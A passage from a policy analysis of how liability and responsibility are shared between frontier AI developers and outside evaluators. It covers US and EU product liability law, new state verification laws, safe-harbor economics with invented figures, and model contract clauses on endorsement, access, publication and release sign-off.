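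In the United States, much depends on what the evaluator tells the public. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. The court reasoned that the publisher had endorsed the shoes for its own profit and encouraged people to rely on the seal. Evaluators who warn readers not to treat their work as approval are therefore also protecting themselves from similar lawsuits.

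Government evaluators have stronger protection. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that victims of an aircraft fire could not sue the federal government over officials' alleged carelessness in certifying the aircraft. Federal law preserves the government's immunity for decisions that involve policy judgment, and the Court found that choosing to spot-check manufacturers' work instead of inspecting everything was such a decision. CAISI could probably use the same defence if someone sued over how it chose to test a model.

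### Blame and payment after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Immunity from lawsuits doesn't protect a government body from blame. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf.

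In September 2020, the House Transportation Committee criticised Boeing's engineering and lack of openness on the 737 MAX, and also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers that December.

Boeing still had to pay. Under a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, it owed more than $2.5 billion: a penalty of $243.6 million, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. Later that year, in the families' lawsuits, it accepted liability for the second crash, which left mainly the amount of compensation to settle. A 2025 agreement with prosecutors added $444.5 million for the families. In November 2025 a federal jury in Chicago awarded more than $28 million to the family of one passenger.

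In the 2021 agreement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. PIP also deceived TÜV. A manufacturer that misleads its examiner loses most of the benefit of the examiner's approval and may be punished for the deception. This matters for AI evaluations that rely on the developer's own figures, as METR's review of Mythos 5.1 mostly did. If a developer supplied false figures, the evaluator might look careless, but the developer would be much more to blame.

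### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products placed on the European market after December 8, 2026. Under Article 21, the previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products. Article 4(1) of the new directive defines software as a product, a question that remains open in America. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* adds that Recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

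Only people, not companies, can claim under Article 5. Article 6 covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property and data, unless they are used only for professional purposes. Larkfield's hospital therefore couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of its computers, though a patient injured during the shutdown might have a claim.

The directive treats safety rules much as American courts do. If the injured person shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, Article 10(2)(b) requires the court to presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A manufacturer that followed the rules gets no corresponding presumption that its product was safe. Under Article 7(2)(f), safety requirements are one of the circumstances a court weighs in deciding whether a product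 was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Article 11(1)(d) excuses a manufacturer only if complying with the law caused the defect, and a voluntary test by an outside evaluator would not meet that condition.

A manufacturer also has a defence under Article 11(1)(e) if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. An evaluator's report that identified the defect would defeat the defence. French courts have rejected the defence in cases about medicines. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes one about the diabetes drug Mediator, in which the Cour de cassation ruled that the producer could not use the defence because it had known of the defect. A report that found no defect would not establish the defence, since a fault that one team missed in a week may have been discoverable with more time or deeper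 access. Article 18 lets member states restrict the defence.

Injured people will find it easier to get such reports. Once they have made a plausible case, Article 9 entitles them to relevant evidence that the defendant holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't hand it over, the court must presume that the product was defective (Article 10(2)(a)). The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely (Article 10(4)).

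A developer can't avoid liability just because the fault appeared after the outside test, when it updated the model. Article 11(1)(c) excuses a manufacturer if the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale, but Article 11(2) removes this excuse if the defect comes from software or an update within the manufacturer's control.

Article 13(1) matters most to anyone who hopes to shift liability to a tester. It bars a court from reducing the manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If the patient proved that Larkfield's model was defective and that the defect helped cause the injury, Larkfield would owe the full amount, even though criminals had used the model and the evaluator had missed the fault. A court could reduce the award only if the patient, or someone the patient was responsible for, was also at fault.

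Article 8 does not make evaluators liable, so an injured person who wanted to sue one would have to rely on national law, which gave French and German implant patients such different results. Article 15 prevents a developer from using a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person, but the developer and the evaluator can still agree on which of them will bear the cost in the end.

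## Do the new AI verification laws protect tested developers from liability?

Three American states passed laws in 2026 on outside checks of AI models or their developers, and none appears to give developers immunity for passing a check. Connecticut and California let courts consider the check as evidence in injury suits, while Illinois requires the largest developers to undergo annual audits. California's original 2025 bill would have granted near-total immunity for certified models.

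The new rules have not yet affected any case. Connecticut's scheme takes effect in October 2027, California has until January 2028 to set its criteria, and the Illinois audits start in 2028.

### Connecticut: what a jury may hear

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which began as HB 5222, lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) for a pilot that developers can choose to join. The pilot ends in March 2031, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). To apply, an organization lists the harms it will check for and proposes an acceptable level of risk for each and a way to measure it, so the state approves standards that the IVOs have largely written themselves.

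Under section 47(e) of the act, a verified developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model, and only if the harm is within the scope the state approved. The developer can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency.

Suppose an IVO has verified that the model made by Larkfield, the invented developer, resists being used to attack computer networks. Criminals use it to damage a hospital's computers anyway, and the hospital sues. Larkfield's lawyers can tell the jury about the verification. They could not mention it if a family sued because the model encouraged their son to harm himself, because the approved scope didn't cover that risk. They also could not mention it if the attorney general brought a case over the hospital attack.

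This is a small gain, since most states already let a company show that it met a safety standard. Connecticut's rule mainly removes the risk that a judge will exclude the evidence. The jury still does not have to presume that the developer took care, and it can give the verification no weight.

In some cases, verification could leave a developer worse off. Without the act, the developer could at least try to use a favourable outside review in its defence against the attorney general. The act bars this for verification by an approved IVO, but not for a review by an evaluator outside the pilot, such as METR. A developer mainly worried about state enforcement might therefore prefer an evaluator the state has not approved.

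The developer also loses the benefit of the rule if it acted wilfully, wantonly or recklessly, materially misrepresented information to the IVO, or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The Office of Legislative Research takes this to mean that such a developer can't use the evidence. Under the act's wording, however, the whole evidence rule stops applying, including the ban on citing verification against the state, so read literally, the act would free a reckless developer from that ban. A court would probably reject that reading, because the legislature can hardly have meant to reward recklessness.

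Recklessness is often in dispute, but the judge may have to form a view of it before deciding whether the jury can hear about the verification.

The exclusion for ignored corrections may be the most useful part of the scheme. An approved IVO can require a change, and a developer that refuses loses the evidence it went through the process to get, whereas METR can only criticise a developer and hope that it responds. The state can also withdraw an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm that the IVO's program was supposed to prevent and that harm reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods.

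The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then it may know how many developers signed up, but probably not how juries treat verification, since injury suits often take years to reach trial.

### California: from immunity to evidence

State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally offered developers much more protection. The March 2025 version would have had the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a model was certified when someone was injured, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even when the injured person has proved it. The only exception was for intentional misconduct. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "legal safe harbor".

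The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis by the committee's staff, showed that the bill's defence would have protected companies that used a certified model as well as the developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not recover damages from the company or the developer, because neither intended the death, though the certifier might lose its designation.

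Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers. It stood to gain from a legal defence, which would have made its certificates more valuable, though it may also have believed that the scheme would improve safety. Twenty-one individuals, including academics and civil society experts, supported the bill. They argued that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies and that independent experts could keep standards up to date.

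Lawyers for injured consumers and groups representing children opposed the bill. So did the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, whose members stood to gain from the defence. In the letters that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, the business groups complained about vague terms such as "heightened care", the attorney general's lack of technical expertise, and the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies, but not about the defence itself.

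In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. This would have protected developers much less than the name suggests, because someone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, and any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to the presumption could have overcome it. In a strict product liability suit, where the plaintiff doesn't have to prove carelessness, the presumption would have been mostly irrelevant.

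By the following January, the presumption was also gone. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) doesn't list any liability protection among the bill's provisions, though its cost estimate still refers to the presumption. TechNet now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was reasonable, since a developer would pay for a demanding review with no promised legal benefit.

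The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes the fact of an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This wording dates from a hearing in July 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records it as one of several amendments McNerney accepted after comments from interested groups. The governor signed the bill on September 9.

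This clause can help either side because it refers to the fact that someone performed an audit to a recognised standard, whatever the result. A developer can cite a clean audit as evidence of care, and an injured person can cite one that found a problem the developer ignored, but neither audit decides the case. The clause is wider than Connecticut's rule because it is not limited to private suits or to harms within an approved scope. A Californian developer could therefore cite its audit when the state sues it for causing harm.

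Under the California law, no company has to use an IVO, and failing to meet one of its standards is not enough by itself to make a company liable. The state must also announce that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI model. An IVO can charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But the company can still choose its own reviewer, as polluting plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there.

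### Illinois: a duty with no reward

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. It is the first American law to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It applies to companies that develop large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with the act. The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

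The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor's report states whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary.

The California Assembly committee described the Illinois audit in detail but mentioned no defence or presumption for a developer that passes. A clean audit would presumably count as ordinary evidence of care, but its value would be limited because it shows only that the developer followed the act and its own plan, not that the plan was good enough or the model safe.

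Only the attorney general can seek the act's penalties, which run to $3 million per violation, and a late amendment states that the act doesn't create a way for private citizens to sue, as the Daily Herald reported. These limits don't make developers immune from suits on other grounds. A hospital can't sue Larkfield for skipping its annual audit. But if Larkfield's carelessness damages the hospital's computers, the hospital can still sue for negligence, and it could try to obtain the audit report as evidence. New York's RAISE Act, another state law on frontier developers, also rules out private suits for violations.

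OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, which lawmakers had amended to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of the audits and the protection of confidential information. Their support shows that large developers will accept compulsory audits without a safe harbor in return, but not that they would accept more liability, which the law doesn't require. A $3 million penalty is also small for a company with revenue above $500 million, and far smaller than the damages a serious accident could bring.

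What a favourable review does for the developer therefore differs widely between these laws and the abandoned versions of SB 813:

| Law or version | Outside review | Effect of a favourable review in an injury suit |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Voluntary | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| California SB 813, April 2025 | Voluntary | Presumption of due care, which contrary evidence can overcome |
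| California SB 813, as enacted | Voluntary | Relevant evidence, but not conclusive |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Voluntary | Admissible evidence, for harms within the approved scope |
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory every year for large frontier developers | Apparently no special effect |

### The proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The proposal that matters most for liability is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released as a discussion draft in June 2026. The draft would require large frontier developers to hire an IVO licensed by CAISI to check their compliance twice a year, and to give it prompt access to staff and unredacted records. CAISI could refer problems to the attorney general.

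According to Kalkar and colleagues, the draft would make IVOs immune from lawsuits except those over willful misconduct. The immunity would not cover developers. If an IVO carelessly overlooked a fault in Larkfield's model, the hospital could not sue the IVO the way French implant patients sued TÜV Rheinland. It could still sue Larkfield, which would probably be the only defendant worth suing. If Larkfield had gone bankrupt, the hospital might recover nothing.

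A reasonable argument for this immunity is that many evaluators are small, and a single claim over a large cyberattack could ruin one. Immunity might also protect an IVO if a developer sued over a harsh report, which would make such reports easier to write. But a careless IVO would have little to fear beyond losing its licence. In a letter about another bill, California's business groups had argued that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence.

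The draft would also override some state laws on AI governance. That could affect the Illinois audits, but whether it would block injury suits would depend largely on the wording. If Congress forbade states to impose safety requirements on frontier models, developers would cite the catheter case, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, to argue that the ban covered negligence claims. That wording could protect them more than anything in the state verification laws.

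The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would also require assessments every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. Kalkar and colleagues do not list immunity or preemption among its main provisions.

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government power to block or reverse unsafe releases. Under the framework that Anthropic published with the essay, an independent evaluator would read the developer's full risk report and publish its disagreements, with few restrictions beyond confidentiality. A draft bill that the company offered to Congress seems more cautious about government power. Kalkar and colleagues say it would let the government act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage.

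An attack on one hospital would probably fall below that threshold. The threshold applies to government action and doesn't limit liability, so the hospital could still sue unless the bill said otherwise. The government's power to stop a release would affect accountability more, because the government would share responsibility for any release it chose not to stop.

### The European Code of Practice

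The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect society widely. The voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet these duties. GovAI notes that developers who sign it promise to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as well as testing the models themselves.

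The Code exempts developers from using external evaluators in two cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed for the same risk. The second is when the developer searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

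The shortage of qualified evaluators makes the second exception important. A developer that made a half-hearted search could try to rely on it, although regulators could ask for evidence of the search. Neither exception transfers responsibility to an evaluator or the state. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it keeps its duties under the AI Act whether or not an outsider took part. Signing the Code can help a developer show regulators that it complied, but it is not a defence to an injured person's claim, which depends on the EU's product liability rules and national law.

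### The case for a safe harbor

A safe harbor could persuade developers to accept deeper reviews. An evaluator's report can be used against a developer in court, so a cautious company might prefer a shallow test or none. If passing a demanding review brought real legal protection, the company would have a reason to open its records and fix what the reviewer found.

Fathom argued to the California Senate that SB 813 combined "legal risk mitigation" with business incentives. It compared IVOs to the private bodies that write accounting standards and certify green buildings. These comparisons suggest that private experts can set useful standards, but they don't show a need for immunity. A company that follows accounting standards can still be sued if its accounts mislead investors.

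Protection could also make the law more predictable. After hearing about a terrible injury, a jury may decide that a precaution was obviously necessary, even if it wasn't obvious beforehand. A developer that met a strict, published standard could reasonably object if it had to pay damages because a jury would have preferred a different one. Justice Scalia had a similar worry about juries and medical devices in *Riegel*.

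The Senate Judiciary Committee agreed that independent review was a strong policy aim but thought a certificate might be enough incentive, since it would help developers win the trust of consumers, business customers and government buyers. Connecticut and California are now trying a similar approach. If few developers volunteer for review, the case for a safe harbor will be stronger.

### The case against it

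If every approved certificate gives the same legal protection, developers have a reason to choose the easiest one to get, and strict reviewers may lose business to lenient ones. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned of such a "race to the bottom". A state can withdraw a lenient reviewer's approval, but only after noticing the leniency, and under the original SB 813 each certifier would have assessed its own independence from industry.

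A certificate can also give a developer less reason to be careful after obtaining it. The committee expected companies to do little more than certification required, although new risks often appear once people start using a model. Under the original bill, a company that used a certified model would even have had a reason not to investigate problems, because it could lose its protection only if it intended the harm.

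The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, pointed out that courts can already give credit to a company that met a good standard. This is a strong objection to a special defence, because a certified developer that was careful already has a good chance of winning a negligence case. The defence matters most when a court would otherwise have found the developer at fault despite its certificate. In some of those cases the court would have been wrong, but in others the reviewer missed something, and the defence leaves the victims to bear the loss.

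### What a partial defence does to the sums

Suppose a cyberattack using Larkfield's model would cost hospitals $500 million and has a 4% chance of happening, so the expected harm is $20 million. A monitor that detects attackers would cost $6 million and halve the chance to 2%, reducing the expected harm to $10 million. The monitor is worth buying because it prevents $10 million of expected harm for $6 million.

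If Larkfield has to pay for all the harm, it will buy the monitor. Its total expected cost is $20 million without it and $16 million with it. In general, a developer that cares only about money buys a safeguard when

*c* < *s*(*p*₀ − *p*₁)*H*

Here *c* is the cost of the safeguard, *H* is the harm, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of harm without and with the safeguard, and *s* is the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for. With full liability, *s* is 1 and the right-hand side is $10 million. If a defence succeeds half the time, *s* falls to 0.5 and the right-hand side to $5 million, so Larkfield no longer has a financial reason to buy the monitor. The tipping point is a 40% success rate for the defence.

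A good reviewer can prevent this by refusing to certify the model without the monitor. Suppose a review costs $1 million and certification gives Larkfield the defence that succeeds half the time. All amounts are in millions of dollars:

| Larkfield's choice | Monitor and review | Expected payments to victims | Total cost to Larkfield | Expected harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review, no monitor | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
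| No review, monitor | 6 | 10 | 16 | 0 |
| Strict reviewer, who requires the monitor | 7 | 5 | 12 | 5 |
| Lenient reviewer, who does not | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |

Larkfield prefers the strict reviewer to no review, as supporters of a safe harbor hope. But it prefers the lenient reviewer to both, because the lenient review saves it $1 million compared with the strict one. Expected harm is then $20 million instead of $10 million. Victims also gain nothing from the strict review in this example, because Larkfield would have bought the monitor anyway to avoid paying damages.

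The enacted laws change these sums much less. If evidence of a clean review helped Larkfield win one in twenty of the cases it would otherwise have lost, *s* would be 0.95. Buying the monitor would still make sense, but a strict review would save Larkfield only $500,000 in expected payments, less than the review's $1 million fee. Larkfield might still want the review for other reasons, such as finding faults or reassuring customers.

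A safe harbor looks better when ordinary liability works badly. Victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the criminals used, or that a monitor would have stopped them. Suppose they succeed in only 40% of cases. Without a defence, Larkfield expects to pay $8 million if it does nothing, and $10 million if it buys the monitor, including the monitor's price. It will do nothing. A complete defence could now change its mind (amounts again in millions):

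| Rule | Total cost to Larkfield | Expected harm | Expected harm left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, no monitor | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Complete defence, strict reviewer | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Complete defence, lenient reviewer | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Compulsory monitor and audit, no defence | 11 | 10 | 6 |

With a strict reviewer, the complete defence halves the expected harm. Victims as a group are slightly better off, though anyone the criminals still harm gets nothing from Larkfield. With a lenient reviewer, victims are much worse off than with no defence. The effect of a safe harbor on victims therefore depends heavily on how well the state can keep lenient reviewers out, which is difficult when nobody yet agrees on what a good review of a frontier model involves.

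These figures are invented, and they leave out legal fees, damage to Larkfield's reputation and any wish to avoid hurting people. Some developers would buy the monitor regardless of the law. But the ranking of the results doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If liability is weak, requiring an effective safeguard and keeping the developer liable protects victims better than offering immunity in exchange for adopting one.

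It is hard to know which safeguard to require. Illinois avoids the question by letting each developer write its own plan and having an auditor check that the developer follows it. If Larkfield's plan met the law's requirements without promising a monitor, the auditor might have no grounds to demand one.

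## Which contract and disclosure terms keep responsibility with the developer?

A developer can promise by contract not to present an outside test as an approval, and an evaluator can secure the right to explain what it found. The two parties can also record who released the model and why. These terms make it harder for a developer to pass off its own decision as someone else's, though they don't determine how a court will rule or whom the press will blame.

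### Endorsement and indemnity

When a spokesman for Larkfield, the invented developer, told reporters that independent experts had found nothing unusual, he implied that they had approved the release. A clause against endorsement would make that a breach of contract. It could read:

> The developer alone decides whether to release the model. The evaluator does not approve, certify or clear it, and the developer will not suggest otherwise. Whenever the developer mentions the evaluation publicly, it will include the evaluator's own summary of what the evaluation covered.

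In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic wrote that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability and that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility". UK AISI's disclaimers serve a similar purpose for British government tests. But these are public statements, and an evaluator that wants to hold a developer to them needs a contract term.

A clause that bars the developer from describing a tested model as approved doesn't bind journalists or customers, who can still describe it that way. The clause also makes the test less useful for marketing, which may make some developers less willing to give evaluators access. If a developer breaches the clause, the evaluator will struggle to prove that it lost money. The evaluator's best remedy is a right to correct the record publicly, even where a confidentiality clause would otherwise prevent it.

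An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Suppose Larkfield's evaluator, Norwick, had signed one in Larkfield's favour. The hospital could still sue Larkfield and win $30 million, but Larkfield could then send Norwick the bill. If Norwick had only $4 million, it would go bankrupt and Larkfield would pay the other $26 million. Other evaluators would learn not to test dangerous models. The contract should therefore rule this out:

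> The evaluator will not reimburse the developer for claims over the release or use of the model. Each party remains responsible for harm that its own carelessness causes during testing.

The second sentence keeps an evaluator answerable if its test escapes and damages a third party's computers. GovAI lists legal protections among the terms that the parties should agree on in advance, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 calls for reasonable protection against retaliatory lawsuits. A developer could ruin an evaluator by enforcing an indemnity even with no wish to retaliate, so indemnities need their own clause. The drawback is that an evaluator with no financial stake in what it misses has less reason to be thorough.

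### The test environment

In the tests that reached real organisations in 2026, Anthropic and Irregular each could have checked an internet connection that neither knew was open. Written duties make it clear whose job that is:

> Before each run, the evaluator will verify that the model can reach only the internet addresses listed in the schedule. The evaluator will monitor every run and stop it if the model leaves the agreed targets. The developer will provide a contact who can cut off the model at any hour. A party that learns that a test has affected an outsider will tell the outsider and the other party within 24 hours.

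Anthropic has since asked its evaluators to accept duties like the first two. The last one matters most to victims, who may otherwise never learn why their systems failed.

Strict isolation makes some tests less realistic, and a small evaluator may be unable to monitor long runs around the clock. A written list of tasks can also lead each side to ignore anything not assigned to it. Testing on the developer's premises, as in OpenAI's embedded assessments, makes tasks easier to divide because the developer runs the systems. But the developer also holds most of the evidence if something goes wrong.

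### Access and time

A developer that settles access as the work proceeds can shorten a test once it starts to go badly. The parties can prevent this by fixing a minimum beforehand:

> The evaluator will have access to the version intended for release, with and without its safeguards, for 20 business days. Days when access fails do not count. If the developer refuses a request for further access, it will give its reasons in writing, and the evaluator may publish the refusal.

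The 20 days come from the EU's Code of Practice. GovAI recommends that developers give evaluators any further information they request, or a specific reason for refusing. This matters because evaluators often don't know which documents they need until testing is under way.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, also treats access and time as minimum conditions. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the standard says an evaluator must at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model, and should ideally have access to its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

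Adan and colleagues think this leaves out the earlier question of whether an evaluator can get and keep such access on its own terms. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power and models were at most partially independent. An evaluator using a frontier developer's servers and free tokens is in a similar position. A contract can guarantee 20 days of access to the current model but probably won't guarantee any access to the next one.

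Besides delays, developers will worry about protecting their secrets, especially if they give testers the same access as a senior employee who does comparable risk assessments, as the Forum demands in its letter.

### Pay

An evaluator that earns more from a clean report has a reason to write one. The minimum protection is simple:

> The developer will pay the full fee on the agreed dates, whatever the evaluator finds or publishes. It will not make a bonus, shares or further work depend on a finding.

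The AI Evaluator Forum's letter includes the same rule, and evaluators can add their own. Apollo Research doesn't let anyone with a financial interest in a company take part in evaluating it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise rules out evaluators who hold equity in the developer they assess.

This clause can't address an evaluator's hope of future work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. With that much at stake, Accenture could feel some pressure even if Anthropic attached no condition to any single fee. Accenture also helps companies and governments deploy AI, so whether it meets the Forum's condition on other business with the developer depends on how much of that work involves Anthropic.

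The letter calls for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. Under a proposal published by Tech Policy Press, frontier developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. An industry body would still be raising the money, and the two parties to a contract can't set up such a fund by themselves.

### The right to publish

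If the developer can veto a report, the public may see only the favourable ones. A better clause limits both what the developer can remove and how long it has to ask:

> The evaluator may publish its findings, methods and limitations. Within ten business days of receiving the draft, the developer may correct factual errors and request the removal of passages that reveal trade secrets, personal or customer data, or information useful to an attacker. The developer may not request the removal of a finding on the grounds that it is unfavourable. The evaluator decides the wording of its conclusions.

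The permitted grounds largely follow the Forum's letter. Brundage and colleagues also want developers to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already prohibits redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Narrow grounds for redaction stop a developer from using confidentiality as a pretext, but they don't help when the crucial evidence really is secret. A narrower clause might have made little difference to Anthropic's redactions in METR's November assessment, since a method that would speed up a competitor's research is a trade secret under almost any definition. An independent referee could at least confirm that the redacted passages were secret and that METR's conclusions followed from them.

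### No silent exit

METR's spring pilot let developers leave silently, even after they had seen their private results. The parties could agree instead:

> If either party ends the work early, both may state publicly when it began and ended, who ended it, and which of the agreed questions remain unanswered.

The Forum's letter calls for evaluators to be open about their access and the broader terms of the evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with a silent exit. Yet the letter links to METR's report from that pilot, alongside work by SecureBio and Transluce, as an early adoption of AEF-1, so an evaluation can apparently follow the standard without this protection.

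METR feared that companies would not join on stricter terms, and it may have been right. Some will also have innocent reasons to stop, such as cancelling the model, and an announcement could make them look guilty. Another gap is that the clause takes effect only when both parties sign, so a developer that breaks off negotiations before then leaves no public record.

### Retesting after a material change

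A developer can keep citing a good result long after the model has changed. Kalkar and colleagues address this with an "evaluation boundary", which limits a finding to the system, uses and conditions specified in the evaluator's record. The record has to list the version and its components, the permitted and excluded uses, the people who operate the system or are affected by it, the outside tools and data it relies on, the controls around it, and anything the evaluator did not review.

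Under this rule, a favourable finding can't travel from one version to the next, or from a company that drafts emails with a model to one that screens job applicants with it. A contract could apply the rule as follows:

> The findings apply only to the version and configuration named in the report. The developer will tell the evaluator about any further training, new tool, longer context or weakened safeguard. Until the evaluator has tested the change, the developer will cite the findings only for the earlier version.

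Under this clause, the developer can keep selling the changed model but must stop applying the old result to it. GovAI goes further and recommends continuous assessment, with a targeted investigation after a serious incident or material change.

Developers update their models so often that a duty to retest each change would overwhelm the few qualified evaluators. The parties will also argue about which changes are material. A finding can go out of date even if the developer doesn't change the model. UK AISI recommends new tests when outsiders discover a new way around safeguards, or release software that makes models better at acting on their own. A contract could let the evaluator declare a finding out of date in such cases, but somebody would have to pay the evaluator to keep monitoring for them.

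### What the published report should state

An evaluator may be free to publish and still leave out what readers need. The contract can oblige both parties to include certain facts in the evaluator's report and the system card, beginning with the exact version:

> Tested: the checkpoint of March 3, with cyber filters off. Released: the checkpoint of March 24, with cyber filters on.

This would have prevented the confusion over which GPT-5 model METR had tested in 2025. An auditor could confirm the version from a digital fingerprint of the model, but the public couldn't, because calculating the fingerprint requires the model's files. Competitors can learn a little about the developer's schedule from the dates, but this seems a minor drawback.

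The report should then describe the access, the hours and the exclusions:

> Two evaluators worked for a total of 150 hours and could not read the model's reasoning. They did not test the released filters, biological risks, or the model's use inside the company.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators say why they developed a test, which risks it addresses, and which contexts the results apply to. Evaluators should also state what they did not assess, both in the model and at the company. Apollo Research points out that many risks depend on matters such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment, which a test of the model alone can't reveal.

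Where several organisations take part, the report should state who did what. In a 2025 international test of AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya had run any models. Someone who saw only the list of participants might later blame the Kenyan institute for a fault in tests it had not run. The drawback of listing what was not tested is that attackers can use the list to find untested areas.

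Next come the redactions, and who asked for them:

> The developer requested four removals, three for security and one to protect a trade secret. The evaluator objected to the trade-secret removal, which covers material that Finding 3 depends on.

METR's November assessment is a good model for disclosing redactions. It opens with a summary of Anthropic's redaction rights and the reason Anthropic gave for using them. A later table lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. But METR wrote that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what was removed, so readers may learn very little even from a complete list.

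Unresolved disagreements belong in the report as well. Otherwise the developer and the evaluator can settle on vague wording that hides the dispute. An entry could read:

> The evaluator recommended a monitor for attacks on hospitals. The developer considers its filters sufficient. The evaluator disagrees.

The Forum's letter asks developers to let evaluators explain how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees. GovAI recommends public reports at least every quarter, including any recommendations the developer hasn't yet addressed. These reports create legal risk mainly for the developer, because an injured person's lawyers could use them as strong evidence. The developer may therefore press for softer wording in the draft, so the evaluator needs to decide the final wording.

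The last item is a release decision signed by someone with the power to stop the release:

> I, Judith Marsh, chief executive, decided to release this model after reading the evaluator's full report. We repaired the fault described in finding 1 and tested the repair. We accept the remaining risk from finding 2 for the reasons below.

Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. Requiring an executive to sign the release decision forces that person to address each finding before the release, and prevents the company from later attributing the choice to a process or to "independent experts". GovAI similarly proposes that a senior employee be formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the company's response, and that the company publish a plan showing which recommendations it intends to adopt. A signed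 decision would also identify who approved the release.

Lawyers will probably draft the answers, and some will be empty. A company could also have a safety manager sign for a decision the chief executive made, so the signatory must have the power to reject it. Publishing the full reasons may reveal how the safeguards work, so the board could receive a longer version than the public.

### Where the standards differ

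The published standards agree on a good deal, including independence and openness about limits, but they judge different things:

| Source | What the evaluator judges | Main demand |
|---|---|---|
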